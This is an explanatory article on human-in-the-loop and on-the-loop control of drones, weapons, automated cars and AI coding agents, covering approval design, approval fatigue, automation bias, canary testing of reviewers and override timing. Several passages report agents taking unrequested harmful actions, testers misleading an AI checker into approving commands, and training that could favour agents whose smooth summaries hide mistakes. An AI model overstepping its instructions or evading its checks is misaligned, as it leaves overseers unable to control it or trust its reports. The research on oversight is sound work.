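# Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop control of autonomous systems that lose contact with their operators

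## What in-the-loop and on-the-loop control mean

Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop control are two ways of keeping a person in charge of a machine that can act by itself. A system has a human in the loop if it cannot take a given action until a person approves it. It has a human on the loop if it acts without waiting for approval while a person supervises and can intervene. The human is out of the loop if no person can intervene before the action takes effect. The terms come from work on remote-controlled vehicles and weapons. People now also apply them to driverless cars and to AI agents, which are programs that use language models to carry out tasks by running commands, editing files or sending messages. All these systems can lose contact with their operators, so that for a time a person cannot see what the system does, cannot command it, or both.

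A drone that searches a road for an armoured vehicle to destroy can operate under three levels of human control. With a human in the loop, the drone marks a likely vehicle, sends back a picture and keeps circling. It dives only after an operator presses a button. With a human on the loop, the drone marks the vehicle and dives at once, and the operator has a few seconds to call it off. With the human out of the loop, the drone attacks whatever matches its target description inside a set area, and nobody can recall it after launch.

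A company might have an AI agent delete unused files from its storage overnight. If an engineer is in the loop, she has to approve each batch, so if she goes home at seven, the work stops until morning. If she is on the loop, the agent deletes batches without waiting for her approval, while she follows the list on a screen and can halt it. If she is out of the loop, she starts the job and finds out the next morning which files were deleted.

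In-the-loop and on-the-loop control differ in what happens when the person does nothing. The drone that needs approval never dives, while the drone that only allows a veto does. Baum and Laux (2026) base their definitions on this difference in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. They call an approval requirement a gate, without which the process cannot proceed, and a power to veto a switch, which can redirect a process that runs without it. If the link breaks, the gate stays shut and the action does not happen. The switch, however, stops working while the action continues, so a human on the loop becomes a human out of the loop without anyone having decided on that.

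### Which decision the loop covers

The loop is a cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. A thermostat reads the temperature, decides whether the room needs heat, switches the boiler on or off, and reads the temperature again. A drone runs many cycles at once. It corrects its balance many times a second, picks a target every few minutes and receives a mission perhaps once a day. A person can take part in some of these cycles but not others, so "in the loop" and "on the loop" mean little unless the decision is specified.

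A single system can be under different kinds of control for different functions. *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, a discussion card for British defence developers, uses the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991, as an example. The pilot finds an aircraft on radar, judges it hostile and releases the missile. The missile then flies to a chosen volume of space, turns on its own radar, finds the target and calculates how to hit it. The pilot is in the loop for the launch but not for the guidance. Baum and Laux find three arrangements in one car, which needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, chooses its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to object.

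In military use, human control can differ most between the mission and the individual strike. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, notes that a human always authorises the use of force and deploys the forces, whatever happens afterwards at the tactical level. He helped to update the US directive on autonomous weapons, which requires human judgment over the use of force but deliberately omits the phrase "human in the loop". If a commander approves a night's mission for ten drones and each drone chooses its own targets, the commander is in the loop for the mission but out of it for every strike. Both descriptions are true, but an official who wants to reassure the public may mention only the first. An article in Just Security, an online forum on security law, describes control as spread across design, command and operation, and warns against assuming control exists where it may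 not.

The everyday meaning of "in the loop" adds another confusion. Keeping a colleague in the loop means sending them information without expecting them to act on it. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) contrast this information loop with a control loop, in which a person sends instructions back to the machine. An engineer who receives an agent's alerts but cannot stop it is only in the information loop.

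### Where the terms come from

The phrase "human in the loop" is at least sixty years old. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA that sorted control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. The engineering behind the phrase owes much to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of vehicles and mechanical arms that people operate from the surface. Steering such an arm by hand over a slow or noisy link works poorly because the operator reacts to what the arm did moments earlier. Under supervisory control, a computer on the vehicle makes the quick corrections, while the person assigns tasks, watches and occasionally takes over. Delay still slows the person's instructions, but it no longer disrupts the movement.

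Sheridan and Verplank also proposed a ten-level scale of automation. As it is usually worded now, the person does everything at level 1. The computer offers options at level 2, narrows them down at level 3 and suggests one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. From level 7 to level 9 it acts first and then informs the person, always at level 7, only on request at level 8 and at its own discretion at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the person. The scale presents these levels as a steady increase, but Baum and Laux object that the step from 5 to 6 differs in kind, because the computer no longer needs approval to act and the person can only stop it. A permission prompt that approves itself after sixty seconds of silence belongs at level 6, even though it looks like a request.

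The US Air Force was using the phrase "on the loop" by 2009, in its *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047*. It expected people to move increasingly from being in the loop to being on it, monitoring how machines executed certain decisions. Speed was a large part of the attraction. Air & Space Forces Magazine described the aim as compressing the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) then set out the three categories for weapons in the form most people now use. Its definition of a "fully autonomous weapon" also included weapons with a human on the loop if the supervision was so limited that the weapons were "effectively out-of-the-loop".

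Weapons lawyers describe an operator who monitors an automated system as on the loop, but researchers who study how people work with machines describe the same operator as out of the loop. In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley treat monitoring as a form of out-of-the-loop performance because the person no longer does the work and loses track of it.

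AI agents have inherited all of these meanings. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), aviation gives the user the duty to prevent unintended harm, autonomous weapons the duty to authorise consequential actions, and machine learning the role of supplying feedback for further training. In practice, users drift from approving actions beforehand towards intervening while the agent runs. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users of Claude Code, its programming agent, let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring, which is plausible, but the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing context or corrections, and the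 figures don't measure how many harmful actions users failed to notice.

Several of these writers would rather drop the metaphor. Wilson and colleagues use the word "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for mentioning a human in the loop to make a system look safe. They add that most decision software contains no loop, since its outputs do not return to where its inputs came from. That criticism fits a program that scores loan applicants better than it fits a drone or an agent, which acts, senses the result and acts again. DiNapoli makes two complaints that do apply here. The first is that whether a human is in the loop depends on where one draws the loop, a problem that naming the decision solves. The second is that the phrase sets no minimum for the quality of the person's involvement. Someone who approves everything unread still satisfies the definition, for example. DiNapoli therefore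 prefers a standard of meaningful human control.

### A link, time and attention

Michael Carey (2026) writes in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that to make a difference, an operator needs a communications link, time to decide and attention to spare, and argues that the war in Ukraine has undermined all three.

Jamming routinely cuts operators off from their drones in a belt some 15 to 25 kilometres deep on each side of the front. Automatic guidance can then finish an attack, so the operator's part often ends when the drone locks on to its target, hundreds of metres before impact. The Cipher Brief, a security news outlet, reports that most systems in the war still have an operator in or on the loop. Carey's conclusion that human approval of every lethal engagement is "effectively dead" therefore goes too far, and he himself makes an exception for drones on fibre-optic cable,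 which nobody can jam.

Even when the link works perfectly, an operator may have too little time to intervene. The C-RAM, an American gun system, shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells, and *Losing Humanity* quotes the military analyst Peter Singer as saying that its operator has half a second to override it. That is enough time for a reflex but hardly for a judgment, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong, makes the operator more likely to go along with the machine. Requiring approval can also be dangerous. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor destroys incoming drones without a human decision on each one, and The Cipher Brief argues that waiting for approvals in a mass attack could lead to more deaths than it prevents.

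Attention is harder to measure, but *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published by Anthropic, describes an experiment that tried. Each of 1,053 paid testers had a session with the agent, and partway through, the experimenters replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic had an interest in the result, since its automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands and the company was about to make that checker the default. Paid testers may also be less careful with a stranger's files than with their own. Still, answering dozens of prompts is tedious in any setting, and Willison (2026), a programmer who wanted more independent confirmation of the checker's security, agreed in his blog post of the same title that "confirmation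 fatigue is real".

On-the-loop supervision does not solve this problem. Mitchell and colleagues cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 called it an irony of automation that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets for handling its failures. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) therefore argue that passive monitoring is not enough and that supervisors need fixed points at which they must review and step in.

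A lost link is usually noticeable because the screen freezes or the approval never arrives. When an operator lacks the time or attention to review a request properly, the approval still arrives as usual and looks the same in the log as a careful one.

### Kinds of lost contact

Contact can fail in part, and the partial failures matter because each leaves the person with a different power.

| Situation | Human in the loop | Human on the loop |
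|---|---|---|
| Delay: pictures and commands arrive late | The action waits, and approval may rest on an old picture | A veto comes too late for anything faster than the round trip |
| One-way loss: the person can see but not command | No approval gets through, so the action does not happen | The person watches the mistake happen |
| One-way loss: the person can command but not see | Any approval is blind | The person can stop the system but does not know when to |
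| Full loss | The action does not happen | The action goes ahead and nobody can stop it |
| Working link, nobody watching | The action waits for someone to return | The action goes ahead although someone could have stopped it |

Spacecraft are the standard example of delay. A radio signal takes roughly 3 to 22 minutes to travel between Mars and Earth, so by the time a controller sees a rover slipping towards a ditch, the slip has been over for minutes. Operators can also be out of contact when the link works but nobody is monitoring it. The standard example is an agent running overnight with a working connection and stop button while the engineer is asleep.

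People who expect a system to lose contact can act before and after the gap. Prior authorisation is permission that a person gives before contact is lost, with limits on what the system may do and on where, when and how often it may act. Baum and Laux treat these limits as "anticipatory" on-the-loop control if people keep revising them in response to what the system does. The limits shape a series of decisions but don't let a person stop a particular one.

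An override is a person's power to stop the system, take over from it or replace its decision. It works only if the command can arrive in time. Recoverability is how far people can undo or remedy an action's effects. The engineer's lost files may be recoverable from a backup, unlike the deaths of the vehicle's crew.

After the event, an audit examines what a system did, on what authority and with what effect. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), for example, tutors read the records of students' chats with an AI system and give feedback on its answers. Their corrections can improve later answers, but the students have already read the earlier ones.

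Nominal control is human control that exists in rules or on a screen but could not have changed the outcome. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group ARI, predicts that on-the-loop supervision of weapons will become nominal under realistic conditions, because short decision windows and automation bias will turn it into rubber-stamping. Control is also nominal when jamming blocks the signal from an abort button, or when the stop button is on the phone of an engineer who is asleep.

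## Choosing which actions need approval first

Whoever sets up human control of an agent has to decide which of its actions need a person's approval. Requiring approval for all of them fills the reviewer's day with trivial requests and leaves little time to think about the few that could do lasting damage. It is better to sort the actions first and require approval only where a person's answer could improve the outcome.

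### Sorting the actions

Sorting actions starts with a list of everything the agent can do. Each entry should give the action's effect and target, because the same command may delete a temporary file or a customer's records. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about the permissions they give to AI agents. The practitioners' decisions depended on the action's scope and risk, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent, and the environment where it was running.

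Four questions then settle how to treat each entry:

1. **Severity.** What is the worst outcome that could reasonably follow if the action is a mistake?
2. **Reversibility.** Could somebody undo the action before the damage is done? A backup that nobody has ever restored should not count.
3. **Frequency.** How often will the agent want to do it?
4. **Reviewer's knowledge.** Could a person tell a good request from a bad one, using what is on the screen and the time available?

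If an action's harm is small or easy to undo, the agent can act and someone can check a sample of its work later. If the harm is serious but builds up slowly, supervision is enough, provided that a person can see the trouble growing and stop it, though people are poor at watching for rare events over long periods. Approval suits actions that could cause serious, lasting harm and that a reviewer can judge. If such an action is too obscure for a reviewer to judge, approval gives only nominal control, so the organisation should forbid the action or change it until a reviewer can understand it.

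For the company whose agent cleans up storage, with a few more duties added, the result might look like this:

| Action | Worst likely outcome | Can someone undo it? | How often | Can a reviewer judge it? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit code in a private copy | Wasted work | Yes | Hundreds a day | Yes | Later review of a sample |
| Move unused files to a holding folder for 30 days | A colleague cannot find a file | Yes, for 30 days | Dozens a day | Yes | Later review, within the 30 days |
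| Release new software to users in stages | A growing number of users meet a fault | Mostly, if someone stops it early | A few a week | Yes, from the error rate | Supervision |
| Permanently delete customer files | Lasting loss | No | A few a week | Yes, if the request shows the owner and last use | Approval |
| Email every customer | A leak or a false promise | No | Rarely | Yes | Approval |
| Run a 400-line script on the live database | Lasting loss | No | A few a week | No | Run it on a copy first, or split it up |

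How often an action occurs matters mainly at the end, when the approvals are added up. If there are too many for the available reviewers, the agent needs narrower powers so that it makes fewer requests. Requiring approval also delays an action when nobody answers. A deletion can wait until Monday, but an interceptor facing an incoming drone cannot wait, so operators have to authorize such actions in advance.

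*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) provides a useful checklist of actions: moving money, deleting things, handling passwords and other credentials, changing permissions and sending messages outside the organisation. Somebody should decide how to treat each one, though the treatment need not be the same for all. Few actions may need approval. Anthropic examined nearly a million actions that agents took through its programming interface, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. However, its own model classified the actions and had no information about what happened in customers' systems afterwards.

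A related scheme for human oversight, produced at an international AI safety meeting in Singapore in May 2026, also matches human involvement to an action's risk and reversibility. Its options are approval, supervision, review of finished batches and help from other AI systems. In the procedure above, the reviewer's understanding decides whether approval is worth requesting, but this scheme treats it as a separate matter. The scheme also differs in relaxing approval as an agent proves reliable, an approach it calls graduated autonomy. The Singapore government's own guidance for agents adds unusual behaviour as a trigger, which sorting by type of action would miss. For example, a routine cleanup that suddenly lists ten times the usual number of files should stop for a person even if cleanups normally do not.

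A good record can justify relaxing approval for frequent, minor actions, but relaxing it for rare, severe ones is risky. If an agent has made *n* independent deletions without a bad one, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is roughly 3/*n*, so after 300 clean deletions, one in a hundred could still be wrong. Somebody must also have checked the outcomes in the record. A long run of approvals is weaker evidence because, as Salerno and colleagues warn, repeated approval may reflect fatigue. Zhu and Cai (2026) set a stricter condition in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*: an agent's powers should grow only where there is evidence that people can detect its failures, recover from them and keep control.

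### How much one person can review

The work that approvals create is easy to estimate:

review minutes per hour = agents × requests per agent per hour × minutes per request

If ten agents each make six requests an hour, and each request takes two minutes to review, they generate 10 × 6 × 2 = 120 minutes of review every hour. That takes two people working without a break, or three who each review for 40 minutes of the hour.

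If agents send 60 requests an hour and the only reviewer can answer 30, agents that wait for answers will run at half the intended speed. The reviewer will be under pressure to spend one minute on each request instead of two. If she does, the queue will disappear, and the log will show 60 prompt approvals an hour with no sign of a problem.

Reducing the number of approval requests is safer than answering them faster. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI did this for Codex, its programming agent. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 took place inside a sandbox, which limits the files and networks the agent can reach, and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have waited for a person's approval, which at two minutes each would have taken 24 hours. A second AI agent reviewed them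 instead, approving 713 and refusing seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, so a person had only three requests to review, which would take six minutes.

But nobody looked at the 713 approved actions. The checking agent stopped about 90% of artificial test cases in which Codex overstepped its instructions, and testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands. The sandbox accounts for most of the reduction in approval requests and does not depend on human or AI judgment. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation therefore tells developers who face too many mundane requests to fix the sandbox's limits before making the checking agent more lenient.

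Approving a plan rather than every step also saves time. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users therefore seem to give plans more thought, although some may simply prefer a different approach. Mitchell and colleagues note that experienced developers sometimes treat a plan as a faithful account of what the agent will do. But the agent may depart from its plan, so an irreversible step still needs its own approval when the agent reaches it.

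### What people approve in practice

Many users bypass approval prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, according to Anthropic, and by June 2026 nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that let certain commands run without approval. These rules were often broad enough to allow almost anything. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff, a sizeable minority of whom allowed every command that began with "python". In Anthropic's data, the share of actions with some form of human involvement also fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex.

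Those who do read the prompts approve 97% of them, but this does not prove they are careless, since a perfect reviewer would do the same if 97% of requests were harmless. Anthropic has some evidence that reviewers miss harmful actions. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with its automatic checker. Users chose which mode to work in, though, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. Experiments in which the researchers know which requests are bad give clearer evidence.

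Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited 113 Americans who did not work in software. Each supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people in one group had to approve or reject every action, and they let through 40% of those seven. Thirty of them allowed an unrequested call to the airport, which is fairly harmless, but 12 let the assistant read private messages and 12 let it permanently delete an old timesheet. They spent about eight seconds on each decision. At that speed one person could serve ten busy agents with time to spare, so a review desk can appear to keep up even when it is overloaded.

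For a second group, a model approved eight routine actions and passed the other ten, including all seven bad ones, to the participant. People still approved 46% of the bad actions, so removing the routine prompts had not made them more discerning. A third group wrote standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, with a choice of "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and when the assistant did ask, they approved two thirds of the overreaching actions. The comparison with this third group is the weakest, because Yan added some of its members later without random assignment. Participants in all the groups had nothing real at stake, and some may have been happy with a lounge pass they had not asked for.

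Programmers have more expertise, but their results are not much better. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six tasks each with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a fault that the supplied tests did not detect, and the instructions had warned that the tests covered only basic functions. The programmers found and fixed 28 of 71 these faults, or 39%. After 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five. Time spent was a better guide than confidence to whether they had dealt with the fault. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they had and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they had not. They also spent a larger share of the successful tasks not typing, so software that measured activity might have marked the careful reviewers as idle.

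Developers probably rely on tests outside the laboratory too. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, most of them at Microsoft, and found that some treated passed tests as a guarantee of correct code. The developers also did much of their oversight before the agent started, by restricting it and working out a plan with it, which a count of approvals would not include.

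Better displays can help people find an agent's errors faster without making their judgments much more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that operates a web browser. In the first study, participants could watch the agent and correct it, but ten of twelve attempts to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium still ended in a wrong answer. The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Participants in these studies often defended a wrong answer by saying that the agent had approached the task reasonably. The samples are too small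 to rule out a modest gain in accuracy, but the results suggest that a clearer account of an agent's work can make its mistakes more convincing.

### Approval fatigue and automation bias

Two weaknesses cause these results, and they need different remedies. One is approval fatigue, which develops with repetition. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how people who click "approve" often enough stop paying close attention to what they are approving. The other is automation bias, which can affect a fresh reviewer on the first request.

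The best-known experiment on automation bias is *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Students watched a set of gauges in a simple flight simulator, some with a computer aid that was usually right and some without. When the aid did not report a problem, students who had it noticed only 59% of these events, while those without it noticed 97%. When the aid recommended something wrong, students followed it about 65% of the time, although accurate gauges in front of them showed it was wrong. Professional pilots made similar errors in a related simulator study that Mosier and Skitka published with colleagues in 1998. Pilots who received a false fire warning shut down a healthy engine, and about two thirds later remembered confirming signs that had never appeared. An officer who approves computer-proposed targets in seconds risks the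 same error.

Anthropic's test with a planted dangerous command, described earlier, gives a rough idea of how much each weakness matters. Fatigue can explain why refusals fell as sessions went on, but not why some 83% of fresh testers approved a clearly dangerous command. Automation bias, ignorance of what the command did, and indifference to someone else's files may each account for part of that. Fewer prompts and shorter shifts would help keep refusals from falling, but most of the failures would remain. To reduce those, the reviewer needs evidence that does not come from the agent, such as the actual list of files, and the knowledge to interpret it.

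### Whether overseeing agents wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem gets worse over time because "oversight degrades the overseer". Good oversight, they say, requires skill in the underlying work, an up-to-date picture of what the agent is doing and a habit of questioning. People maintain these by doing the work themselves. When an agent takes over the work, they are left to approve plans, commands and explanations that arrive faster than they can read them. Their skills therefore fade while checking gets harder.

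The paper also describes a feedback loop. Developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate agents. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour agents that write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make later reviewers more likely to miss mistakes. This can happen without any developer intending it if success is measured by approval, whether or not the reviewer was careful.

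The claim that checking depends on skill is well supported. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, self-described beginners in Python resolved 17% of the hidden faults and advanced programmers resolved 57%, though those groups had only six and seven people. The claim that overseeing agents erodes this skill has weaker support. Mitchell and colleagues draw on research into deskilling, developers' own accounts of losing touch with their code, and early brain-activity measurements of people who wrote essays with a language model. Much of this evidence concerns people who use AI for their own work, and it does not follow the same overseers of agents for months to see whether they catch fewer faults. Dissanayake and colleagues found no link between experience with agents and success at resolving faults. With 36 participants, they could have missed a moderate effect but would probably have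 detected a large one.

One of the three objections that Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that people can judge search results at leisure, whereas an agent asks them to authorise steps in a plan that is already under way, and that agents are changing too fast for users to catch up. The evidence on adaptation is mixed. Experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it more often, which may mean that they have learned when to step in. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers resolved 28% of hidden faults in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen how their first solutions had fared. Practice may explain some of the rise, but it suggests that people improve when they learn what they missed, though in ordinary use they seldom find out.

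Better explanations and logs may not solve the problem, because tired people don't read explanations closely and explanations can themselves mislead. This fits what Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw with their new display.

The last objection is that agents will become so well aligned with their users' wishes that nobody will need to watch them. Mitchell and colleagues respond that such alignment does not exist yet, and that training on the preferences of worn-down reviewers may not produce it. Companies have meanwhile adopted a more modest version of the idea by giving routine approvals to automatic checkers. This is a serious reply to the concern about fatigue, since checkers do not tire. Anthropic's checker blocked as large a share of dangerous commands late in a session as early on. But automatic checking makes the concern about skill more pressing, because a person who is asked about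 only three of 10,000 actions gets the hardest ones and has had almost no practice.

Mitchell and colleagues therefore suggest changes to both the reviewers' job and the interface they use. Reviewers could write down their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, regularly do some of the work without AI, and rotate between tasks. Their employers could stop rewarding them for the number of approvals. Mitchell and colleagues concede that people may dislike interfaces that slow them down, even when those interfaces reduce overreliance. They present the remedies as options drawn from other fields, and most still need testing on people who oversee agents.

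### Testing reviewers with planted errors

An organisation can test how well its own approvals work without settling this debate. It can plant known errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries, among the real requests and count how many the reviewers catch. Approving a canary must do no harm. In Anthropic's experiment, only the text of the prompt was false, so the dangerous command never ran. Canaries should appear at random times and resemble mistakes the agent might make.

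Suppose a reviewer answers 30 requests an hour, six hours a day, for 20 working days, or 3,600 requests in total. Her employer plants 40 faulty requests among them, one in the first three hours of each day and one in the last three. Some would delete files that are still in use, and others would send a customer list to the wrong address. She catches 26, or 65%. With only 40 trials, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 50% to 78%.

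| | Planted | Caught | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three hours | 20 | 17 | 85% |
| Last three hours | 20 | 9 | 45% |
| Whole day | 40 | 26 | 65% |

A gap this wide between the two halves of the day is unlikely to be chance and suggests fatigue. If she had caught 45% in both halves, shorter shifts would have helped little, and improving her training or the information in the requests would have helped more. The employer should also count how many sound requests she refused, because a reviewer could catch every planted error by rejecting everything.

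If the agents make ten dangerous requests a month and the reviewer catches 65% of them, three or four get through. A second reviewer with the same catch rate would reduce that to about one (10 × 0.35 × 0.35 ≈ 1.2), but only if the two reviewers' misses were independent. Two people who read the same misleading summary will tend to miss the same requests. If the employer instead limits the first reviewer to three hours of reviewing a day, she can answer 90 requests rather than 180. The employer must then find another reviewer for the rest or cut the number of actions that need approval.

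The score depends on which errors are planted. Among the tasks that Dissanayake and colleagues set, the share of hidden faults that programmers resolved ranged from 8% to 75%, so an employer could obtain almost any score by choosing easy or hard examples. Copying the agent's past mistakes and reporting the catch rate for each type separately is safer. The programmers were also sure of the faulty code they passed, so reviewers' confidence is no substitute for testing them. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance. If reviewers can lose their jobs over a low score, they will learn to recognize planted errors rather than dangerous actions.

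## Giving supervisors an override that works in time

When an action goes ahead without approval, safety depends on a supervisor who can step in while the system runs. The term "override" covers four ways to do this, each needing different equipment: vetoing an action before it starts, stopping it once it has started, taking over the task, and reversing the result afterwards.

A system can offer some kinds of override without others. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years as a psychologist working with Patriot, an American air-defence system, to explain how its two modes differ. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot cannot fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts the engagement. The operator can still abort a missile in flight, but cannot reverse a hit.

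| Power | Who should hold it | What the link must do | If two people disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto before the act | The supervisor on duty | Show the planned action and carry a refusal back before it starts | One refusal blocks the action |
| Stop | As many people as possible, including those beside the machine | Carry one short command; a button on the machine needs no link | "Stop" beats "continue", and a named person must clear the restart |
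| Takeover | One trained person at a time | Carry live pictures one way and steering the other, with little delay | Whoever has control keeps it until an agreed handover |
| Reversal | The owner of the affected records or property | Reach the affected system before the damage spreads | Nothing more changes until the owner decides |

An organisation needs to settle these rules in advance, because two people giving conflicting commands may not be able to talk to each other. "Stop" should normally win because a needless stop usually causes only a delay. But an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air and a car should not stop on a level crossing, so the stop button on such machines should put them into a safe state rather than cut the power.

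When a supervisor takes over, there is a risk that two people will steer at once. On Airbus airliners with sidesticks, the computers add the two pilots' inputs, so a pull and an equal push cancel out. The aircraft warns the pilots when both are steering, and a button on each stick lets one pilot shut out the other. A remote-control station needs something similar, such as a display that always shows who is in control.

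A slow link can also make commands conflict, because one operator's "go" may arrive after a "stop" that a colleague sent later. If every command carries the time it was sent, the vehicle can reject a "go" more than a few seconds old and obey a "stop" of any age.

### The time test

An override works only if the whole sequence, from noticing the problem to the machine coming to rest, fits into the time before the harm:

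detecting + understanding + deciding + sending the command + stopping < time until harm

Suppose a delivery vehicle is travelling at 5 metres a second and its software has not recognised an open trench 40 metres ahead. It will reach the trench in 8 seconds. The remote supervisor takes 3 seconds to notice that something is wrong, 4 to understand what it is and 2 to decide to stop the vehicle. Her command takes 0.5 seconds to arrive, and the vehicle takes 1 second to brake. The whole process takes 10.5 seconds, so the vehicle reaches the trench 2.5 seconds before it could have stopped.

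| Design | Seconds needed | Seconds available | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.5 | 8 | −2.5 |
| Faster link (0.1 seconds) | 10.1 | 8 | −2.1 |
| Alarm when the sensors disagree (detecting takes 1 second) | 8.5 | 8 | −0.5 |
| Same alarm, with the trench marked on the picture (understanding takes 2 seconds) | 6.5 | 8 | +1.5 |
| Marked alarm, plus a standing rule to stop first and ask later (deciding takes 0.5 seconds) | 5 | 8 | +3 |
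| Original design at half the speed | 10.5 | 16 | +5.5 |

Link delay is easy to measure, but eliminating it would save only half a second here. The supervisor spends most of the time noticing and understanding the problem. Driving at half speed gives the largest margin but lengthens every trip. A vehicle that slows down only when its sensors disagree would get some of the benefit while adding less travel time. If it stops and waits for an answer, the supervisor can take as long as she needs.

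Even with an average margin of 1.5 seconds, many interventions could come too late, because people's response times vary. In experiments on drivers taking over from automated cars, the standard deviation is often around half the mean, and a few people take far longer than the rest. If intervention times averaging 6.5 seconds varied that much and followed a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, about one in four would exceed 8 seconds. For 95% of interventions to arrive in time, the average would have to fall to about 4 seconds.

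Some harm builds up over time. If a storage agent wrongly deletes 20 files a second, it will delete 210 during a 10.5-second response. A company that can tolerate losing only 20 must limit the agent to just under two deletions a second, or make sure that it can restore the files.

### How well people supervise

The supervisor in the time test has probably spent hours watching the system work properly, which makes her worse at stepping in. Bainbridge (1983) explained why in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper mainly about industrial plants. Designers, Bainbridge argued, leave operators the tasks they do not know how to automate, along with the job of checking the automation. But an operator who is out of practice may make things worse at first when she takes over.

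She also lacks a current picture of the plant. Operators who ran a process by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who has to intervene suddenly must act on very little information. If a computer decides faster than she can and uses more data, she cannot check its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

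Bainbridge concluded that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. The evidence came from experiments that the psychologist Norman Mackworth ran in the 1940s, in which people watched a pointer move round a dial in equal steps and reported the occasional double step. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that. They did better than Bainbridge's conclusion suggests, since they still caught nearly three quarters after two hours, but a supervisor who missed a quarter of emergencies would be a poor safeguard.

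In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested how well people take over when automation fails. They gave people a navigation task with advice from an expert system, a program that applies stored rules, and then made the system fail. After the failure, people who had left the whole task to the system understood the situation less well and took longer to decide than people who had worked by hand. These effects were smaller when people had kept some control over the decisions. The researchers attributed the effects mainly to people passively receiving answers instead of actively working on the problem.

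Researchers have timed how long drivers take to steer, brake or press a button after an automated car asks them to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average times from 129 studies, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. Drivers were slower if they were holding a device or looking at something else, and faster if the request came as a sound or vibration rather than only as a visual signal. Age had no consistent effect.

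These figures partly reflect how much time the drivers had. The slowest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, in which nobody needed to hurry. An earlier review, which Zhang and colleagues cite, found that drivers with 3 seconds available took 1.14 seconds on average, while those with 7 seconds took 3.04. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found that tight deadlines tend to produce quick but poor takeovers. When the deadline is very long, drivers may treat the early request as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest that the car should predict how long the particular driver will need in the current traffic and add a buffer, though they say the idea needs more research.

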